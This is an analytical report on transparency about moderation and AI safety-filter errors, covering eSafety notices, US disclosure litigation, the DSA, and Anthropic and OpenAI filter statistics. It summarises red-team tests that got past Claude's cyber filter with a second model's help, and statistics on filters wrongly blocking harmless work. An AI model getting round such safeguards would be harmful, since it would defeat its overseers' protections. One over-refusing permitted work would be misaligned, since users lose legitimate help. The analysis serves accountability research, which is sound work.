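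eSafety sent the periodic notices to Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp in July 2024. Each company had to report every six months for two years on child sexual exploitation and on sexual extortion, which is blackmail using intimate images. The first answers cover June to December 2024 and appear in eSafety's *A baseline for online safety transparency* (2025). Companies had to name every tool they used to find known abuse images. For each one, eSafety asked, "Were the tools used on all or only parts of the service?" It also asked whether the tool checked all material by default, where the company got its hashes and how often it updated them.

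| Subject of the question | Some of the answers |
|---|---|
| **Share of abuse material found by tools, not user reports** | YouTube 99%, Snapchat 67%, Discord 60%, WhatsApp 31%; Apple did not track it |
| **Number of languages covered by grooming tools** | YouTube 104, Xbox up to 22, Discord 1 |
| **Share of grooming flags that people reviewed** | Xbox 100%, Snapchat 76.9%; Google could not say |

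The share of detected material that tools found leaves out everything that nobody found, as does the figure TikTok seems to have reported as recall in the EU. For example, Google reported that tools found 99% of the abuse material it detected in Gmail. At the time, it checked Gmail for known images but not for known videos or new material, and users could not report abuse from within the service. With so few user reports, the share would have been close to 100% however much the tools missed. eSafety warns that a higher share of user reports may only mean that reporting is easier.

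Language counts have a similar weakness. YouTube's list of 104 languages includes Latin and two invented languages, Volapük and Ido, but doesn't specifically include Cantonese, which is among the most common languages in Australian homes. A tool that covers Punjabi could also still miss most grooming in Punjabi.

The report's comparisons of tools for known images, new images, livestreams and grooming do not give any company's precision, recall or false positive rate. The accompanying error figures, 1 in 50 billion for PhotoDNA and 99% precision for Thorn's classifier, do not come from the companies' answers.

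eSafety came close to getting better figures. Microsoft said that people reviewed every flag from Xbox's grooming tools, so it could presumably have worked out how many flags were wrong. Snap could have done the same for the 76.9% that its staff reviewed. eSafety would only have had to ask how many of the reviewed flags the reviewers rejected.

That question would not suit every company. Meta and WhatsApp said their language tools produce a score, which their systems combine with other signals to rank reports for human review. No cut-off score triggers a review. eSafety could instead ask these companies what share of the top-ranked tenth of reports turned out to be violations, or whether the scores are calibrated.

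### Discord's abandoned tool

Discord tested a tool that warned teenagers about messages that might be grooming, and had people check a statistically significant sample of what it flagged. It then dropped the tool because the signals were not accurate enough, according to eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3*, which covers the second half of 2025. eSafety criticised Discord for not committing to improve the technology or bring it back.

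Readers can't judge this dispute without the error rate. A warning that is wrong half the time may still be worth sending, since a false alarm takes a teenager only a moment to dismiss. If it is wrong 99 times out of 100, teenagers will probably learn to ignore it. Snap also sends warnings, based on who the sender is. It reported that 99.64% of the Australian teenagers who received one clicked through to the message, and only 0.30% chose to report or block the sender. Most of the messages may have been harmless, or the teenagers may have ignored good advice. A precision figure would help show which.

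Because eSafety asks the same questions every six months, its reports show changes in the tools companies use. In the first report, none of the companies used tools to detect live abuse in video calls. By the third, Microsoft had built one for Teams, and Meta had begun using classifiers based on large language models to look for grooming in Instagram's private messages, sometimes with automatic enforcement. eSafety says the reporting has kept pressure on companies, though they may have planned some of these changes anyway. eSafety's summary gives no error rate for either tool.

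Outsiders also have to take the answers largely on trust. Companies must answer truthfully, but eSafety did not run technical tests to verify every response. It withholds some information, including commercially confidential details and the specific signals companies use to detect offenders.

### When a company does not answer

eSafety sent Twitter a notice with 31 questions about child abuse material in February 2023, three weeks before the company merged into X Corp. X replied by the deadline but left gaps, and supplied the missing information 37 days late, after eSafety wrote to it. eSafety imposed a fine of A$610,500 in October 2023, according to Cosoleto, in *Elon Musk’s X Corp loses court challenge over eSafety Commissioner’s child abuse*. X challenged it in court, and eSafety began its own case seeking a penalty.

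X argued that it did not have to answer a notice addressed to a company that no longer existed. The Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024, and an appeal court did the same in July 2025. X then admitted that it had left five questions or sub-questions unanswered and had answered others only in part, although it could have done better. In May 2026, the court ordered X to pay an agreed penalty of A$650,000, plus A$100,000 in costs.

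In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*, the judge (Wheelahan, 2026) considered a penalty near the maximum of A$687,500 appropriate so that it would not be "simply a cost of doing business", though for a company of X's size it may still be one. The court also kept X's full responses confidential because they describe its detection systems in enough detail to help offenders get around them. That is a much weaker reason for withholding an overall error rate.

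Other companies have delayed disclosure. Telegram answered a 2024 notice about terrorist material five months late. It went to court instead of paying the resulting fine of A$957,780, then dropped its case in November 2025, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*. X asked a tribunal to review the notice it had received about terrorist material, so eSafety published its March 2025 report on the subject without any answers from X.

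A company can also comply without giving a figure, because the Act requires it to answer only "to the extent that the person is capable of doing so". Apple could not say what share of abuse material its tools had found because it had not tracked this. It told eSafety it was setting up a process to track it, which suggests that asking for a figure can lead a company to start measuring it. But the first time eSafety asks for recall, many companies could probably answer truthfully that they don't know.

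X has since accused Australia of undermining US law with plans to strengthen enforcement of its social media ban for under-16s, partly by giving eSafety wider powers to gather information, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk's X Says Australia Social Media Ban Crackdown Undermines International Law* (2026). In the United States, companies have much stronger grounds for refusing to answer a regulator's questions.

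### What California and New York asked for

California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required social media companies to post their moderation policies and report to the state attorney general twice a year. They had to state whether and how they defined five kinds of content: hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. They also had to describe how automated systems enforced their terms and when people reviewed the results.

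The law also required figures for each of the five categories, including how many posts a company had flagged and acted on. Companies had to count posts flagged by software separately from those flagged by staff or users.

New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act, which took effect in June 2025, covers the same five kinds of content as California's law. X called the act's reporting rules a "carbon copy" of California's, according to Justia's *X Alleges New York’s “Stop Hiding Hate” Act Impinges Free Speech*.

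Neither law requires companies to report accuracy, precision or recall. AB 587 came closest by requiring them to report how many decisions they reversed on appeal, which would have given a minimum count of wrongful removals for categories such as hate speech. The EU template does not require such figures for specific kinds of speech.

### Why the California law fell

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. A law that dictates what someone must say usually has to pass strict scrutiny. Few laws meet this test, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts are more lenient when a law requires a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. This exception comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers'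 advertising.

A trial judge refused to block AB 587 in 2023, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with X in September 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it held that the reports on the five categories were probably not commercial speech. They went beyond the terms on which X offers its service, because X would have to give its opinion on what counts as hate speech or disinformation and whether to moderate it. The figures would also require X's opinion, since a company can't count hate speech without first deciding what it is.

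The lenient test therefore did not apply, and the court found that the provisions would probably fail strict scrutiny because California could have informed consumers in less intrusive ways. The court suggested, for example, requiring a company to disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining why it had removed them. Such a sample would be more useful for checking errors than anything in AB 587, because outsiders could compare the posts with the platform's published rules.

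The appeals court had decided only that X was likely to win. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then agreed to a settlement that included a permanent injunction against the disputed reporting provisions. In March 2025, a federal trial court ruled that the law violated the First Amendment, according to Justia. Because the case settled, the state never defended the law at a full trial.

### Why the New York law has survived so far

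X sued New York in June 2025, and Manhattan federal judge John Cronan dismissed the case on 26 August 2026. X had argued that the law would expose it to lawsuits and large fines unless it disclosed "highly sensitive and controversial speech" (Stempel, 2026). Cronan found that companies only had "to speak truthfully about their offerings" (*Judge Dismisses Musk’s X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation*, Insurance Journal, 2026).

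The two courts disagreed mainly about what kind of statement a moderation report is. New York's side treats moderation as part of what a platform offers its users and advertisers, as ingredients are part of food. In this view, a company can choose its own rules and only has to describe them honestly. Fortune (2025) reported that the law's sponsors accused X of using the First Amendment as a shield against accountability.

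X objects that the state has chosen the subjects, and that they are politically charged. Even a company that answers "we do not define hate speech" has taken a public position, which its critics can use to demand stricter moderation. The objection is strongest against the questions about definitions and much weaker against a question about when people review a classifier's decisions, which a company can answer without giving a view on hate speech.

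A similar issue arose in a case about another New York law. That law requires social media networks to have a policy on hateful conduct and sets penalties of up to $1,000 a day for knowing violations, according to Mann and Polster's *New York Court of Appeals Roundup* (2026). On 23 June 2026, the state's highest court concluded that companies do not have to adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct. The ruling will affect how the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, handles a challenge to the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026).

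The Second Circuit could also reverse Cronan's decision if X appeals. X had told Cronan that the Second Circuit recently endorsed the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, according to MLex's *X Corp. defends legal challenge to New York content-moderation law* (2025).

### Whether an error rate would fare better

No US court appears to have ruled on a law that requires platforms to publish precision or recall, so it is unclear whether a state could demand these figures. The closest precedent may be a Texas law that requires platforms to publish counts of moderation decisions and the share of appeals that succeed. The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld those requirements in 2022 as factual disclosures, but the Supreme Court vacated the judgment in 2024 on other grounds.

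A requirement to disclose an error rate is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than a requirement to define hate speech. A company could recheck 500 random removals against its own rules and report that 460 were correct without giving its opinion on any controversial subject. The company, rather than the state, would choose the categories and the rules.

A state that required only a plain accuracy number could still lose in court. If a court decided that moderation reports are not commercial speech, as the Ninth Circuit did for AB 587's categories, the lenient test for commercial disclosures might not apply even to that number. A state would also weaken its case by asking for precision on "hate speech" specifically, or by having outside reviewers apply an official definition. Requiring recall is riskier than requiring precision, because a company would have to estimate how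 much prohibited speech it leaves up, which would cost more and leave more room for political pressure. Any ruling on these points could also affect state laws that require disclosures from frontier AI developers.

The subject matter also makes a difference. eSafety's reports mostly concern child abuse and terrorist material, while AB 587 and the New York law deal largely with speech that is legal in the United States. A state could ask how often reviewers reject hash matches for known child abuse images without asking companies for an opinion on a political controversy. Companies would then probably object mainly to the cost of measuring, which is small if their staff already review the matches.

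## What AI developers disclose about their safety filters

AI developers publish some error figures for their chatbots' safety filters, but they mostly choose which ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that its filters against cyberattacks catch nearly all the harmful requests in its own tests. Its figures for how often these filters block harmless work appear only in charts and cover only some kinds of work. OpenAI may soon have to disclose more, because the EU placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA) in August 2026.

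### Where the filters sit

A developer can screen the user's prompt, the model's answer or the account behind them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, one of the reports the company publishes with new models, describes a cyber filter with two stages. A "probe" measures the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. The probe screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The classifier uses the conversation and the probe's result to determine whether to block the conversation.

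Either stage can miss a harmful conversation. If the probe sends 98% of harmful conversations to the classifier and the classifier blocks 98% of those, the system blocks about 96% overall.

On most interfaces, Anthropic sends a blocked Fable 5.1 request to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it outright. Vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions the company released in November. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, added extra protections against misuse, and uses monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity.

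### How this differs from moderating posts

The public cannot inspect blocked prompts, because only the user and the developer see them. If a harmful answer gets through, there may be no second user to report it.

Users may also be unaware that a filter has affected them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the switch to a weaker model as visible to users. But the software blogger paddo reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that many users concluded in July that Fable 5 itself had got worse. An outside tester then showed that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

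People trying to get past a chatbot's filter can adapt faster than spammers because they get an immediate answer to each attempt and can reword it within seconds. A recall figure from a fixed set of harmful prompts is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter resists a determined attacker, and developers test that separately.

The two kinds of error also differ greatly in the harm they can do. A wrongly blocked student gets a weaker answer, while a missed request could in the worst case help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and argued that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. That seems reasonable for a temporary filter. The public still needs the rate of wrongful blocks to know how much the filter hinders legitimate users, especially if it stays in place for a long time.

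### What counts as a wrongful block

Whether a block is a mistake depends on what the developer meant to block. In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited use** | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| **High-risk dual use** | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
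| **Low-risk dual use** | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| **Benign use** | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Some blocks would count as correct even though the blocked users would presumably disagree. Blocking a security professional who has written permission to test a client's network would count as correct, because that work belongs to the second category. So would blocking a vaccine researcher under the biology filter, which is designed to block professional work in virology.

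Anthropic calls the third category, low-risk requests, largely a "safety margin", meaning requests that it would mostly like to allow but blocks to be sure of catching worse ones. A filter's precision therefore depends on whether these blocks count as mistakes. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 requests, of which 100 are prohibited, 400 are high-risk, 300 are low-risk and 200 are benign. Its precision is 50% if the low-risk blocks count as mistakes and 80% if they don't.

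Widening the margin works much like lowering a threshold. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic also widened the margin temporarily for that model while it works to reduce the false positive rate.

The policy can also change. Starting with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic's filters let users look for flaws in source code, which helps defenders most, but still block searches for flaws in compiled programs. Blocking a source-code search is now clearly a mistake, whereas under Fable 5's original rules it could have been part of the safety margin. False positive rates measured under the two policies can't be compared unless someone rejudges the old requests by the new rules.

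### How often the filters trigger

Anthropic published clearer figures for ordinary traffic in its earlier research than in its recent announcements. In January 2025, its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* described filters trained on examples generated from a written list of rules. These filters increased the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. A later version combined probes with classifiers. It refused 0.05% of production traffic and used a fortieth as much compute as the classifier Anthropic compared it with. Fable 5.1's two-stage cyber filter follows this approach.

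A refusal rate includes both correct refusals and false positives, so it gives only an upper limit on the number of false positives. If a filter refuses 500 of 1,000,000 exchanges, it has wrongly refused at most 500. That isn't enough to calculate its precision, because the 500 could include 450 harmful requests or five.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published at Fable 5's launch in June, reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. A session can contain many exchanges, so the same filter can have a much higher rate per session than per exchange. If a filter blocks 0.05% of exchanges at random, a session of 100 exchanges has a 4.9% chance of at least one block. The 0.05% and 5% figures still can't be converted into each other, because real blocks will cluster in certain sessions and Fable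 5's filters were unusually broad. Comparing two developers' filters therefore requires knowing whether each counted exchanges, sessions or users.

In August, Anthropic reported that an update had cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. It didn't give a starting rate, so fallbacks could have dropped from 4% of requests to 0.6%, or from 0.4% to 0.06%. Some of the drop could also come from the new classifier missing requests it should catch. Anthropic checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement didn't include a recall figure.

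### The error figures in one place

The table brings together the main published figures on filter errors from Anthropic and OpenAI. It does not cover Google's Gemini models.

| Filter | Measure | Result | Tested on | Who judged the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fable 5.1, cyber** | Recall | "Fully saturate" the test | Harmful examples from several categories | Not stated in the text |
| **Opus 5, cyber** | Recall | "Nearly the same" as Fable 5 | Harmful examples from several categories | Not stated in the text |
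| **Fable 5.1, cyber** | Wrongful blocks | Chart only: fewer than Fable 5, more than Opus 5 | Defensive coding by users of two older models | A language model |
| **Fable 5.1, cyber** | Wrongful blocks | Chart only: fewer than Fable 5, similar to Opus 5 | Searches for flaws in source code | A language model |
| **Fable 5, biology** | All fallbacks | Down about 85% | Anthropic's products, in testing | Nobody |
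| **Fable 5, all subjects** | All triggers | Under 5% of sessions | User sessions | Nobody |
| **gpt-oss-safeguard** | F1 score | 82.9% and 79–80% | Two test sets | The test sets' labels |

The filter sections of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 cards give no sample size, margin of error or breakdown by language for these results. They describe one difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 as "likely within noise", so Anthropic must have some idea of the uncertainty.

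High recall is limited evidence of a filter's accuracy if the test is saturated, meaning so easy that it can't distinguish good systems from better ones. Even if a filter catches all of 300 harmful examples, its true recall on similar requests could be as low as 99%, and its recall on requests unlike those in the test could be much lower.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the July results as a drop in coverage from 100% for Fable 5 to 99% for Opus 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, he called this "a great trade" because the filters triggered on only 5% of the FrontierBench benchmark, down from 42%. That seems right for most cyber requests, particularly since monitoring may catch some of the misses later. The trade would be harder to defend for biological weapons, where one missed request could matter more than interrupting thousands of students.

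Anthropic's measurements of wrongful blocks have the advantage of using real traffic. For defensive coding, it sampled cyber-related sessions from two older models, used a language model to identify the purely defensive ones, and compared how many of these each filter blocked. Using a language model to classify sessions protects users' privacy better than having staff read them, but it may misclassify the same requests that the filter does, especially if both were trained on the same policy. Having people check a few hundred of its classifications, with users' consent where necessary, would show how reliable they are.

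Another problem is that Anthropic drew its sample of searches for software flaws from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out. It used the same method for Opus 5. Harmful searches that the probes missed can't be in the sample, so the share of harmful searches that the filter blocks could look higher than it is. TikTok's apparent method of calculating recall has a similar problem.

### OpenAI's filter models

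OpenAI has published scores for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that other developers can download and use as filters. A developer writes a policy, and the model reasons about whether an item breaks it. On a test set that OpenAI released in 2022, both models had an F1 score of 82.9%. On ToxicChat, a set of conversations with chatbots, the larger model scored 79.3% and the smaller one 79.9%, according to OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*.

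F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Three different filters can each have an F1 score of 80%: one with 80% precision and 80% recall, one that catches every violation but is wrong about a third of the items it flags, and one that never flags anything wrongly but misses a third of the violations. A hospital and a children's app would want very different filters from this list. F1 also changes with the share of violations in the test set, because precision does.

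OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform these models. The scores also don't measure how often the filters around ChatGPT make mistakes, and neither do the scores of 82.8% and 81.3% that OpenAI reported on the same two sets for another model, which it calls "internal-safety-reasoner".

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding unnecessary refusals. This means that at least one of the two got better and neither got worse. The claim is useful because a developer can't achieve this merely by making a model more or less cautious. But it doesn't establish how often the model refuses harmless requests, which could be one time in ten or one in ten thousand.

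### Refusals by the model itself

Anthropic reports much more precise figures for refusals by its models than for blocks by its filters. It sends each model harmful and harmless requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas, with the production filters switched off. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% (±0.06 percentage points) of the harmless requests and responded safely to 99.53% (±0.08 points) of the harmful ones.

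The 0.34% leaves out the filters, so it is not the overall rate at which Fable 5.1's users run into wrongful refusals. If the filters wrongly blocked 1% of the same requests, up to 1.34% would be wrongly refused or blocked.

Anthropic also combines seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian) in its overall results, so readers can't see whether the model does worse in Hindi than in English. Of the seven, only English and French are among the EU's 24 official languages.

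Even these careful figures are hard to compare over time. In its July card, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 gave safe responses to 98.51% of the harmful requests on claude.ai. In September, it reported 99.54% for the same model. The reported failure rate fell by more than two thirds, from 1.49% to 0.46%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.49% to 0.59%. Anthropic attributes differences like these to "routine evaluation updates". It republishes older models' results beside the new ones, so readers can compare models within one card.

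OpenAI and Anthropic also publicly record some corrections to their system cards. OpenAI added a dated change log to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 also has one, which lists a change to the description of one safeguard.

### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders can test a chatbot for wrongful blocks more easily than they can test a social network for wrongful removals, because they need only an account and a set of harmless questions. Testing whether the filter misses harmful requests is harder, because testers might lose their accounts for sending them.

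*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gave Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, and counted how many the safety filter blocked. It used Opus 4.8 as a control, which helps separate blocks caused by Fable's filter from questions that any Claude model might refuse. According to the paper, Anthropic can retune the filter at any time without changing the model, so the result applies only to the day of the test.

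Ordinary benchmarks have also tested the filters by accident. Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If the testers marked every blocked question as wrong, and the filter blocked easy and hard questions equally often, it blocked about 40% of the questions. These questions resemble what the filter is meant to block far more than most chatbot questions do, so the rate for ordinary users was surely much lower.

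Results on another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, allow an estimate of how many tasks the filters diverted to the weaker model. The pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed itself, 17.6% for those diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a simple weighted average, the filters diverted (22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6) of the tasks, or about 15%. Nothing in the article suggests that these tasks were dangerous, but the calculation can't show whether each diversion was a mistake. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the filters may not account for the whole gap in pass rates.

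Anthropic has published a cleaner comparison. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a difference in their scores shows how the safeguards affect performance. According to paddo, the difference was 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. This difference reflects how much worse the user's result is after a block, which a false positive rate doesn't measure. But it also depends on the fallback model, Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 were nearly as good as Fable, the filter could block half of all harmless tasks and barely lower the score.

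### Tests by people trying to break the filters

Developers supplement recall figures with tests in which specialists try to get around the filters. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic hired the company Trajectory Labs, which spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. Its testers didn't get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they produced one with the help of a second, less capable model. They found no method that worked across all tasks.

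Another company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. With a sample this small, its true success rate on similar harmful questions could still be as high as about 3%.

These attack results are useful because the testers adapt to the filter, but they don't measure recall. They depend on the testers' skill, time and budget, and a criminal group may have more of all three. A filter could also withstand every attack by blocking nearly everything, so the results are most informative when the developer also reports a numerical rate of wrongful blocks at the same settings. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 while blocking less defensive work. This is the right comparison, but readers have to estimate the reduction in blocked defensive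 work from a chart.

### What the AI laws require

Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet rules including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Neither appears to require developers to publish their filters' error rates.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The EU code is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter lists input and output filtering as an example of a safeguard, and companies that sign it send detailed reports to the EU's AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, from which companies can remove details that would weaken their safeguards if published.

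Both sets of rules focus on severe risks, so they give developers more reason to discuss misses than wrongful blocks. Even a filter that wrongly blocks thousands of biology students every day would not be causing a catastrophe. Anthropic is therefore probably publishing its charts of wrongful blocks voluntarily and could leave them out of its next card.

Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027, so no company has reported under them yet. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could recheck a sample of a filter's blocks in a few days. But BDO's audit of X shows that an auditor may test little if nobody has defined what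 an error figure should contain.

### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The DSA is the law most likely to require error figures for a chatbot. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first chatbot designated under the DSA and had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

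According to *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (Southern, 2026), OpenAI counted about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million.

OpenAI had already published DSA transparency reports before ChatGPT's designation, and both the company and the Commission have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). The designation adds risk assessments, independent audits, access to data for researchers and more frequent reports. The first report under these stricter rules is probably due in early 2027.

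It is unclear how many of ChatGPT's filters that report will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, so they may not cover conversations in which the model never searches the web. Ofcom made a similar distinction in the UK when it listed ChatGPT Search but not the whole chatbot.

A second difficulty is that the Act defines content moderation as covering illegal or prohibited material "provided by recipients of the service", here meaning users. A prompt fits that description fairly well, but an answer written by the model does not, so OpenAI could argue that it need not report errors by a filter that screens only answers. The Commission could reply that the user's prompt and the answer are hard to separate, but it would be easier to settle the question in guidance before the report arrives.

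Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine rather than a platform also affects what OpenAI must disclose. Search engines are exempt from reporting accuracy by language, from the DSA's rules on complaint systems, and from sending each decision to the public database. If ChatGPT remains only a search engine under the Act, OpenAI won't have to keep the record of reversed decisions that outsiders can use to calculate a minimum number of wrongful removals on Facebook or TikTok.

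## Which figures would make a filter accountable

To check a filter's error rate, an outsider needs to know what the company measured, on which items and against whose judgment. No existing regime requires companies to disclose all three. In the table, "possible" means Ofcom could require the disclosure in a notice.

| | EU platforms (DSA) | EU message scanning | Ofcom notices | Ofcom tool standards | eSafety notices | New York law | AI system cards |
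|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Error measure** | Accuracy, precision, recall | Error ratio | Possible | False positive rate | None so far | None | Developer's choice |
| **Fixed formula** | Partly | Yes, in the old form | Possible | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Fixed test items** | No | Flagged items | Possible | No | No | No | No |
| **Misses** | Yes | No | Possible | Optional | No | No | Sometimes |
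| **Breakdowns** | Language, system | Type of material, technology | Possible | Evidence on bias | Service, tool | Five kinds of content | Some, by subject |
| **Target set in advance** | No | No | Not so far | No | No | No | No |
| **Outside check** | Auditor paid by the company | Commission compares reports | Ofcom can demand data | Review of documents | Fines for incomplete answers | State enforcement | Testers hired by the developer |
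| **Who sees the figures** | Public | Public | Public | Developer and accreditor | Public, in summary | The state | Mostly public |

Only the EU template for platforms requires companies to report misses, and it lets them choose the test items. A better rule would require fewer figures and define them more precisely. It could drop accuracy altogether, since a filter that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate when one item in a thousand breaks the rules.

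### Precision needs a sample size

Precision is the cheapest useful figure, since a company only has to recheck a random sample of removals. If p is the measured precision and n the number of items in the sample, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If reviewers recheck 1,000 removals and uphold 97%, the margin of error is about one percentage point either way. Splitting the same 1,000 across the EU's 24 official languages leaves about 42 per language and widens the margin to about five points. At the same 97% rate, each group of 42 has a 28% chance of containing no mistakes, so six or seven languages would probably show perfect precision by chance.

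A one-point margin of error in every language would require 24,000 rechecks. An annotator working for Wei and colleagues labelled about 600 Reddit comments an hour. At that speed, rechecking 24,000 short posts would take only 40 hours, though videos and disputed cases take much longer.

A rule should also specify how to calculate the margin. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the usual interval tends to be too narrow when precision is near 99% and the sample is of moderate size. If a sample of 42 contains no mistakes, the formula above gives a margin of zero, although the true error rate could be as high as about 7%.

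A company can raise precision without improving its filters, most simply by raising the threshold for removal and missing more violations. It can also combine easy and hard cases in one figure. Suppose it removes 900,000 copies of known images with 99.9% precision and 100,000 suspected hate speech posts with 70% precision. Its overall precision is 97%, even though the hate speech filter wrongly removed 30,000 posts. Separate figures for each system would reveal this. Lenient reviewers are harder to detect, so independent reviewers should recheck a random part of the sample without seeing the company's verdicts.

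### Recall costs more, but not always too much

The work needed to measure recall depends on how many missed violations reviewers have to find. About 400 are enough to estimate the number of misses to within 10%, and about 100 to within 20%. If one in 1,000 of the posts left up is a violation, reviewers would have to label about 400,000 randomly chosen posts to find 400. Wei and colleagues put the exact number for a 10% margin at 383,762.

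At 600 posts an hour, that would take one person about 640 hours, or four months of full-time work. Repeating it in 24 languages every six months would take about 16 full-time workers. A small forum couldn't afford this, but TikTok, with thousands of moderators in the EU, could, though finding people who read Maltese may be harder than paying them.

The margin of error for recall is often narrower than the one for the number of misses. If a filter catches 900 violations and misses about 100, a 10% error in the number of misses moves recall by less than one point, from 90% to 89.1% or 90.9%. Regulators could therefore accept a rougher count of misses from a filter with high recall, which helps because its misses are also rarer and harder to find.

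Stratified sampling reduces the work further. In the version that Wei and colleagues recommend, the company:

1. scores every post left up with a classifier and sorts the posts into equal-sized groups by score
2. has people label a few posts from each group, 50 in the main simulations, to see how much the outcomes vary
3. takes most of the remaining sample from groups where the outcome is uncertain
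4. multiplies each group's violation rate by its share of all posts and adds up the results.

Suppose 1,000,000 posts left up include 1,000 violations, and a classifier places 800 of them among the 20,000 highest-scoring posts. Estimating the number of violations to within 20% would require labeling about 96,000 posts chosen at random from the full set. Dividing the sample between the two groups in the best proportion would reduce that to about 31,000 posts, with roughly 6,700 from the high-scoring group and the rest from the other 980,000.

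In the simulation by Wei and colleagues, 4.1% of the comments that a keyword filter left up were toxic. Estimating that share to within 20% took 2,247 labels with random sampling, about 1,240 when a simple word-based classifier sorted the comments, and about 940 when a stronger language model sorted them. The resulting range for the filter's recall was 28.9% to 37.9%. On real Reddit comments, the method reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%.

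Sorting posts by a classifier's scores saves less work if the classifier gives many violations very low scores, because those violations are then scattered among a huge number of harmless posts. A company should therefore sort the posts with a classifier other than the filter it is testing, because that classifier may give higher scores to some violations the filter misses.

Companies can also use a language model to label the sample. Pinterest does this for its daily prevalence estimates, and Dobi and colleagues report that it cut costs by more than a factor of ten. The labelling model makes mistakes too, but a company can correct for them if it knows the model's recall (r) and false positive rate (f):

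True prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

If a model labels content with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, correcting for its errors changes a measured prevalence of 0.19% to 0.10%. But if the false positive rate is really 0.15%, the corrected figure should be about 0.04%. A rule that allows labelling by models should therefore require companies to publish the models' error rates, measured against human labels.

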